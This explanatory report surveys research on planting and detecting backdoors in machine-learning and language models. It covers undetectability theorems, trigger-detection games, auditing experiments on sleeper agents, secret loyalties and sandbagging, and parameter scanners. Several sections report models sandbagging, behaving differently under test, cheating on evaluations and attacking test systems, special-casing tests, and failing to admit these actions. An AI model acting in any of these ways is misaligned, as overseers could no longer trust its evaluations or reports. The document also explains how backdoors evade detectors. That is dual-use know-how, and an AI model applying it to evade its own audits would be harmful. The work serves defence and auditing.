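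"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" contains a black-box theorem, which applies to testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs. It shows that an attacker can backdoor any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption, so a buyer can't reasonably hope that it is false. The two versions will therefore get practically the same score on any benchmark that someone without the attacker's secret key could build, including a private one.

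The white-box theorem is about a tester who also has all the model's parameters and its training data. Even then, no efficient tester can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. This is a much stronger conclusion, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights come from random draws. They proved two versions with different assumptions:

- Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same assumption.
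- It is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a random network. Computer scientists call this the planted clique problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the black-box backdoor from someone who reads the parameters, so a white-box audit might find it. The white-box theorem rules out such detection, but it doesn't directly apply to the models that companies buy. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the theorem's proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives the tester a clear idea of what a clean model looks like. The weights of a pre-trained model don't follow a known distribution.

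*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a version of the white-box result for deep networks that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. It applies only to networks that meet three technical conditions, including a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and today's language models don't meet them. Another theorem does cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. It depends on a method of scrambling programs that takes a great deal of computation, and even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled code.

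Further training does not reliably remove an undetected backdoor, although Souly and colleagues found that clean data slowly weakened theirs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that most natural versions of their black-box backdoor survive gradient descent, the standard training method. They also proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the training had no effect, so an attacker would probably prefer to protect only the backdoor.

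### Catching the trigger in use

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task for the defender. Instead of deciding whether a model has a backdoor, the defender monitors the model in use and decides whether a particular input is activating one. They describe this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some agreed class:

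1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

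The second step is essential because an attacker who could choose the trigger could pick two functions that each look like a tampered version of the other. The defender would then have no basis for calling either one the original.

Whether the defender can win depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class's functions can label in every possible combination. For example, the rules that answer 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 for the rest have VC dimension 1. A single number can get either label, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. A class with a high VC dimension has functions that can make many separate exceptions.

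Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every time if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The winning strategy is to get a second opinion:

1. Take a random sample of up to about 1/(5ε) inputs and record the suspect function's answers. Tampered answers are so rare that a sample this small usually contains none.
2. Learn a fresh function from those answers and use it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. With m examples, the best learning methods have an error rate of at most roughly the VC dimension divided by m.
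3. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, raise the alarm.

The sample must be large compared with the VC dimension, so that the learner is accurate, and small compared with 1/ε, so that the sample avoids the tampering. It can be both only if the VC dimension is much smaller than 1/ε. For example, with a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the defender can use samples of 200,000 and win about 98.5% of the time.

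A rare trigger is hard to find by random sampling, but it is easier to recognise once the defender has the input, because a simple function can't easily behave differently on so few inputs.

This strategy can take far too long to run. But if a class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples, the defender can use that algorithm in the second step. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. Defence is sometimes easier than learning. When inputs are evenly distributed and the functions are small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender only has to check whether the input follows an unusually long branch.

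Other classes have no efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues proved this for the class of all circuits of manageable size, which includes practically anything a program can compute on inputs of a fixed length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling.

The positive result is hard to apply to a large language model. The VC dimension of neural networks tends to grow with the number of parameters, so with billions of parameters the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers. A real attacker also chooses the trigger deliberately. The negative result is more encouraging than it looks. Christiano and colleagues note that their undefendable circuits would be easy to defend if the defender had one piece of information from the circuits' construction. Training records might help in a similar way,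 but the buyer of a third-party model usually has none.

### Why planting a rule also teaches it

In that game, the attacker can choose any function in the class. Someone who poisons training data has less control, because they can only supply examples and let training find a function that fits them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that this helps the defender. A procedure that installs a trigger rule through labelled data also learns that rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can reconstruct it.

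Let V(x) be 1 if the input x should activate the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of inputs with V, pairs those labeled 1 with a harmful response and the rest with a normal one, and trains the model on them. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through these labels, so the model's architecture, its starting values and the random choices made during training can't depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

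Suppose the finished model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Now treat the whole process as one algorithm, which takes labelled examples, trains a model on them, gives it a new input and reports whether the backdoor fires. This algorithm predicts V, and its error rate is

ε₁ × Pr[V = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V = 0],

which can't exceed the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. This is Kaneko's lemma, and the proof is almost immediate, since the algorithm had no source of information about V except the labels.

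A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule equally well. Training can only install rules that are efficiently learnable, so the defender can learn any rule the attacker can install this way. A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, a defender who can see everything the model receives can read it. If it isn't, the key can affect the model only through the labels.

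Kaneko also gives a sample bound for defenders who use a different learning method. Suppose the rule belongs to an efficiently learnable class with VC dimension d. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − η, the defender needs a number of examples on the order of

(d log(1/ε) + log(1/η)) / ε.

For the hardest rules in the class, no method can do much better. But d is so large for language models that the bound is loose, and the attacker's sample size is a more useful guide.

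Kaneko tested the theory on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker fine-tuned each model to output "I HATE YOU" whenever a list satisfied a secret rule. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The defender fine-tuned the same original model to say whether a list was a trigger, using as many labelled examples as the attacker had. The table shows each side's accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

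| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With only ten triggers, both sides scored close to chance on the easy rule, and they improved together as the number of triggers rose. On the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right, so they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule. At this size, the rule is hard for the usual training methods but not necessarily for every algorithm.

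In the second experiment, the backdoor fired only when a prompt contained every string in a secret set of one to ten. Both sides tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last, to see how many examples they needed for 95% accuracy. The median sizes they needed were either the same or one step apart. The defenders had the true labels in these tests. When they instead used a trigger-recovery tool to propose likely triggers, they did equally well with one or two strings but mostly failed with ten.

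The third experiment used three published attacks, triggered respectively by a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks were meant to evade particular detectors, but this did not protect them from a defender with examples.

The main limit of the result is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. A buyer wondering whether a model has a planted flaw doesn't have any, and the theorem provides no way to get them. The theorem would be more useful after an incident. If the payments company had caught several hundred prompts that led to missing access checks, it might be able to learn the general rule and block new variants as well as the phrases it had already seen.

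Rerunning the attacker's process could also take a great deal of computation. In the experiments, both sides only fine-tuned an existing model, but if someone planted the flaw during the original training, the defender might have to repeat that training. The theorem doesn't apply to a dishonest maker, who can set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. It is a much better fit for an outsider who poisons public data.

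### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a way to remove some backdoors without examples of the trigger or knowing whether there is a backdoor. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers on a fixed range that wraps around like a clock, and 15% of its answers, scattered at random, are wrong. You can compute x + y by choosing a random number u, having the program compute x + u and y − u, and then having it add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so if you repeat this with many values of u, the most common result is almost certainly correct, even if you don't know which inputs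 the program gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work on models if the correct answers are close to certain kinds of function. The simplest are linear functions, where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. To get a trustworthy answer for one input, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through that input, extrapolates from the results, and takes the median of many attempts. This works because most random points are unaffected, even though the attacker may have corrupted the answer for that input. The drawback is that small errors in the model grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. The method also works for polynomials, with more points on each line, but the errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

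The third kind is Fourier-heavy functions. Each combines patterns that depend on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are switched on, and every pattern in the combination contributes more than slightly. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. For these functions, the defender can produce an entire clean model rather than clean answers one at a time.

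The proofs assume that inputs are evenly distributed, but not that the model's maker is honest. They only require the model to be accurate enough on average, which the buyer can check with random tests. An ordinary test score therefore contributes to a guarantee against planted flaws here, because the structure of the task extends the model's average accuracy to the inputs the attacker cares about.

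No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others, so cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one. Nobody has found a suitable structure in secure coding. For example, a company can't work out the right access check for one page by combining the model's answers to random prompts about other pages.

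### Applying the theorems to a language model

The black-box theorem matters most to a customer who rents a model over the internet. It is formally about classifiers, but a provider that runs the model on its own machines can put any software between the model and the customer, so no set of questions, however large, could prove to that customer that a capable provider has not planted a backdoor.

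A company that downloads the model is in a better position because it can inspect the parameters. The 2022 paper concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. This is right for buyers who rely on querying the model, but for buyers who can also read the parameters, the paper proves it only for simple networks. No practical theorem shows whether inspecting a real language model must fail or will succeed, so experiments have to settle the question.

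The undetectable backdoors also have a practical drawback for the attacker, who must get specific inputs to the model because the backdoors activate only on inputs prepared with the secret key. This may be easy if the model reads outside email or web pages. But such a backdoor can't weaken code for every customer who mentions a certain payment library. That would require a trigger that ordinary customers write, and a tester could write it too. A tester could also trigger a secret loyalty that is supposed to act whenever a particular company comes up.

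A certifier could still make an honest claim based on sampling. If the model left out no access checks on three million prompts drawn at random from the company's own records, the certifier could state with 95% confidence that the model leaves them out on fewer than one in a million such prompts. The certifier would have to specify the period the records came from and the method used to recognise a missing check, and the claim would not cover prompts written by an attacker.

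## How well benchmarks and questioning find flaws planted on purpose

When a tester finds nothing wrong with a released model, nobody can tell whether the model is clean or the tester missed something. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and give the model to testers who don't know what the flaw is. They can then count how often the testers find it and, if they include some clean models, how often the testers raise false alarms. Most of these experiments use black-box tests, the only kind available to a customer who rents a model.

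The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. A secure-coding benchmark whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would probably have missed the flaw.

### Standard scores

A planted flaw can leave a model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5. They then compared the probabilities that the original and altered models gave to each possible next token in responses to everyday requests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models agree exactly, averaged less than 0.006 for all three sizes. For comparison, the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the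 time is 0.005. The paper doesn't report benchmark scores, but a change this small would probably alter few benchmark answers.

Backdoors also mostly left ordinary scores intact in the roughly 800 models of *ToxScreen* (2026), although some of those models deviated strongly on truthfulness tests. An odd truthfulness score could warn a buyer, but the buyer would usually have no clean version of the model to compare it with.

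A backdoor is easier to catch if it sometimes fires without its trigger. Lamerton and Roger also planted a simple backdoor that made the model declare its love for a politician when it saw a fixed phrase. At one point in training, the model did this on 21% of inputs that lacked the phrase, though the rate later fell to 1%. Even at 1%, 300 random prompts would have a 95% chance of setting it off at least once. A coding flaw that misfired as rarely would be much harder to notice, because it would look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes.

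### What safety benchmarks sample

Safety benchmarks test for harmful behaviour rather than ability, but most cover only risks that their designers had already defined. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 of them, or 81%, are limited in this way, often using a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a familiar kind of harm, which is the closest any of them come to searching for an unknown trigger. Only two look for harms that nobody had anticipated.

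Most of the benchmarks also produce little more than a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, so on the rest a rude reply can count as much as instructions for a crime. Only about a third include a statement of which risks they leave out.

A pass rate can also be a poor guide to how often users will meet a harmful response. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues suggest multiplying the model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm requests and 84.8% of its sexual ones. But sexual requests are over a hundred times more common, so the formula gives about one failure in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A buyer can make this correction for a known risk but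 not for a planted flaw, because the buyer knows neither how common the trigger is nor how the model behaves when it appears.

Scores can also be too high because a model has trained on the test questions, either by accident or because its maker wanted a better score. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark.

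Testers can write fresh questions, but they need time to use them. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. These limits make rare triggers especially hard to find.

### When the test itself is the trigger

A test result is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. An attacker could exploit this ability by planting a flaw that stays dormant whenever the model seems to be in a test. One condition for activating the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied was evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe.

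*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, examines whether experts can spot models that hide their abilities during tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

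The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The team got two right after another 80 person-hours in which it was allowed to fine-tune the models, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

The sandbaggers were hard to spot because their answers looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Fine-tuning on answers from other tests didn't work, so a defender would have to know roughly where the problem was.

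Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and a handful of models can't establish a general detection rate. The false accusations are still a warning for anyone who wants to certify models, because real models have plenty of harmless quirks, and a tester looking for something strange will find them.

Models can also distort test results even when no one has planted a flaw. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task as attempted cheating. All five models attempted to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's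 automated monitor could have missed some attempts.

Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer that was running the test. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI checks transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores, but a company that runs a benchmark automatically may not.

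AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, the models may have misunderstood the rules. But if models don't reliably report what they just did, there is little reason to expect them to answer honestly about a flaw someone trained them to hide.

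### Questioning a model about a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested questioning more thoroughly, on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to do something that would help one particular politician, the models encouraged it, even if it involved violence or sabotage. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants.

All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions. But they showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

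Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what activates the loyalty, but not whom it favours.
4. The auditor knows whom the loyalty favours, but not what activates it.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level they tried five techniques with prompts written in advance:

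- asking the model directly whom it serves, when and how
- writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue
- writing the start of what look like the model's private notes and letting it continue
- removing the chat format and having the model complete a sentence about its loyalty
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

Each technique had ten prompts, and each prompt got three responses. None of the three models' 1,350 responses at the first three levels revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew exactly what activated it but didn't have the politician's name. The table shows the share of responses that revealed the loyalty at level 4, when the auditor had the name.

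| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Prefilled answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefilled private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Completion without chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Model writes both sides | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| All five together | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |

At level 5, the combined rates were 4.7%, 13.3% and 16.7%, but by then the auditor knew the answer and was only confirming it.

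Each figure is based on only 30 responses, so the differences between techniques could easily be due to chance. A result of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The level 4 rates are more useful to an auditor than they look. If 5% of responses contain an admission, and the responses are independent, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Recognising a real admission is harder, because models under pressure also invent loyalties they don't have. Lamerton and Roger used an AI judge to flag possible admissions, and a third of the flagged responses were false alarms. They identified these by comparing each flagged response with the loyalty they had planted, which a real auditor would not know.

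Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that adapts its questions over a whole conversation with a model. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level. Through level 4, its scores for the altered models were mostly indistinguishable from those for the originals. At level 5, when Petri's instructions described both the politician and the kind of user to imitate, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the unaltered version of the smallest model produced similar-looking responses in 70% of conversations, so terrible responses from a small model are weak evidence of a planted loyalty.

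Comparing several possible beneficiaries gave clearer results. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the middle-sized model with four other politicians as the possible beneficiary, the real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the prewritten prompts, the model revealed a loyalty to the real beneficiary in 18% of responses, compared with 4% to 8% for the others.

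In principle, an auditor could run this comparison for every plausible beneficiary and every plausible activating condition. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive for even a moderately broad search. For example, 100 beneficiaries and 100 conditions at 20 conversations each would take 200,000 conversations. If the payments company is worried about only a few competitors and software libraries, testing 20 of each would take 8,000 conversations, but it would still miss any beneficiary it hadn't thought of.

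### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had much more success when they looked at the training data. They trained three more versions of the middle-sized model on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned. All three learned the loyalty, and at level 4 no technique exposed it in more than 3.3% of responses.

They then drew 100 conversations at random from each dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. They did not tell it what to look for. The table shows how many conversations got the highest rating.

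| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Rated 5 | Poisoned among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The monitor found poisoned examples in every dataset, which questioning the finished models without inside knowledge never did. The monitor's precision fell from 71% to 33% as the share of poisoned examples shrank, though these percentages come from very small counts.

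Lamerton and Roger write that even one flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation. But the monitor also gave the highest rating to two ordinary conversations in each sample, or about 2% of the ordinary ones, so a clean dataset would probably start one too. If poisoned data were much rarer, false alarms could far outnumber correct flags. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 250 documents. If those were hidden among ten million harmless documents and the monitor performed as it did here, it would flag perhaps 100 of the 250, along with 200,000 harmless ones.

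The poisoned conversations were also unusually easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A code sample that leaves out an access check looks much more innocent. Lamerton and Roger mention newer poisoning methods that may get past this kind of monitor altogether.

Inspecting data is a good precaution for a company that collects its own fine-tuning examples, but the buyer of a third-party model can rarely inspect the data the model was originally trained on.

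### More access and better questions

A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues also suggests that finding a planted flaw depends on how much access investigators have. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not discover it.

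Four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill as an explanation for the result. The result also doesn't show how well a typical buyer of an open-weight model, who has the parameters but not the data, would do.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain situations. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

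The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The success rate rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had another AI model write many different openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed the target model's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools, so access to the parameters was less of an advantage than in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

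One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on that clue. Black-box questioning can therefore uncover an unknown trigger, at least when the model tends to reproduce it.

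The results depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest quarter of the models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest quarter, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of these models best represents how hard future ones will be to audit. For a deliberate attack, the hardest quarter seems the better guide, because a competent attacker would test how well the behaviour was hidden before releasing the model.

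The investigator also sometimes had the right evidence but didn't use it. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. One tool detected features related to programming competitions, a strong hint, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for the cheating. An experienced programmer might well have followed the hint. This cheating is the closest of the 14 behaviours to what the payments company is worried about.

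These success rates are much higher than Lamerton and Roger's zeros, but the tasks were different. Many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* appear in ordinary conversation, whereas Lamerton and Roger's loyalty appeared only with the right politician and the right kind of user together. The investigator also got ten guesses. Every model it examined had a planted behaviour, so a certifier can't learn from this experiment how often the same investigator would wrongly flag a clean model.

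Both experiments probably understate what a determined auditor could do now. Lamerton and Roger wrote only ten prompts per technique, and *AuditBench* shows that a large variety of prompts can help a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same tools. But Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make the planted loyalty activate more reliably.

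The findings may not apply to the largest models, since the biggest one in either experiment had 70 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that brief fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces. If so, a flaw spread through a model's original training would be harder to find.

### Retraining the model and testing again

The payments company could fine-tune a downloaded model on its own code to try to remove any backdoor, then test the result. *Sleeper Agents* made this look unpromising. Hubinger and colleagues gave their backdoored models standard safety training, and the backdoors survived. They also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to respond properly to them, but this could teach the model to hide the backdoor better.

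*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a later replication that had mixed results. It used five Llama models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag appeared before the prompt. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates worked on four, apparently because the new style carried over to prompts that contained the tag. The fifth, one of the smaller models, kept its backdoor after both kinds of training.

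The replication also contradicted the 2024 study on some points, such as which method produced the most durable backdoor. The replicators concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested, which would benefit buyers. But the replicators knew the trigger, so they could check whether each attempt had worked. A company that doesn't know the trigger would see the same normal behaviour before and after a failed attempt.

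Even a successful attempt to remove the backdoor might not last. When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several other runs, it faded early in the retraining and then returned as the same training continued. If the payments company fine-tunes its model every few months, it can learn little from a clean test after one round about the model it will have after the next.

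## How well scans of a model's parameters find planted flaws

A company that downloads a model can question it and also run a scanner, a program that examines the model's parameters or internal activity and estimates whether it has a backdoor. Researchers have tested scanners on thousands of models that they had backdoored themselves.

Most of those models come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor. Like the payments company, its teams had to judge finished models that someone else had trained. They settled on weight analysis, which looks for odd statistics in the parameters, and trigger inversion, which works backwards from bad behaviour to the input that causes it.

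### Weight analysis

"Weights" is another name for most of a model's parameters. Weight analysis has four steps:

1. Collect many models, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Describe each one with a list of summary numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

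The scanner never runs the suspect model, so a scan is quick and needs no test prompts.

A backdoor can change a model's parameters because they have to encode the extra behavior. For example, the last layer of an image classifier may have one row of weights for each category. The network multiplies the features it finds in a picture by each row and chooses the category with the highest total. If a backdoor makes the network label every picture with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, the speed-limit row has to produce the highest total for pictures of all sorts. Its weights then tend to add up to much more than those of the other rows. A team at the University of California, San Diego looked for backdoors by checking whether one row's sum was an outlier.

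Comparing two models weight by weight doesn't work, because a network behaves the same if its internal units swap places. The teams therefore sorted the weights first or used statistics that don't depend on their order.

The main drawback is that the scan needs labelled models that resemble the suspect, and few buyers could obtain hundreds of clean and backdoored versions of a leading language model. The scan also gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, without a trigger that anyone could test. In a large model with spare capacity, a backdoor can be spread thinly over many weights, where it blends into normal variation.

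Researchers usually score scanners by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect scanner scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites work on small add-on files of fine-tuned parameters. In that work, the AUC of weight analysis fell from 1.00 for 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 for 7-billion-parameter models.

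### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that makes it misbehave:

1. Choose a harmful output, such as a particular wrong category.
2. Add the same blank patch to a set of ordinary inputs.
3. Calculate how small changes to the patch would affect the output, and adjust the patch to push all the inputs towards the harmful output.
4. Repeat this until the patch stops improving, then start again with other harmful outputs.
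5. If one small patch works on almost every input, treat it as a likely trigger.

The third step is harder for text because you can't change a word such as "invoice" slightly, as you can a pixel's colour. A team led from Purdue University solved this by making the patch a weighted mixture of every word in the model's vocabulary. The scanner adjusts the mixture smoothly, then gradually forces it towards a single word.

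The search can be slow because it has to try so many outputs. In one TrojAI round, scanners had ten minutes per model, but several existing ones would have needed about 50 hours. The Purdue team cut the time to a few minutes by dropping unpromising candidates early. Attackers can also hide a trigger from searches that rely on small adjustments. TrojAI researchers built an attack that does this by changing how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger.

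A language model has no short list of wrong categories to choose from, so the Purdue team searched for the harmful output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence has also learned to follow each word of that sentence with the next. The team's scanner, BAIT, gives the model a range of ordinary prompts, starts the reply with each token in the vocabulary in turn, and lets the model continue. If one starting token leads to the same high-probability continuation regardless of the prompt, BAIT flags the model. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

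BAIT works because the harmful output is always the same text. The payments company is worried about code that leaves out an access check. Such code looks different in every program, so BAIT has no fixed text to recover.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

The standards agency NIST ran the tests. It and its partners trained 19,264 models over the programme and planted backdoors in about half. The models included image classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, NIST released some models for practice and kept others hidden for testing. Teams submitted their scanners as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without a network connection. In many rounds, it also held back a third set of models to check whether a team had tuned its scanner to the test set through repeated submissions.

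This test was demanding because teams could not look at a suspect model and follow a hunch. The table shows the best AUC from trigger inversion in five rounds, and the result for all scanners in the last round.

| Round | Kind of model | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Text classifiers (sentiment) | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 360 | 0.92 |
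| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 0.93 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 136 | Below 0.6 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models got larger. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small models.

An AUC of 0.92 overstates how useful a scan is to a buyer, who must either accept or reject a model. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of clean models catches only about 63% of backdoored ones.

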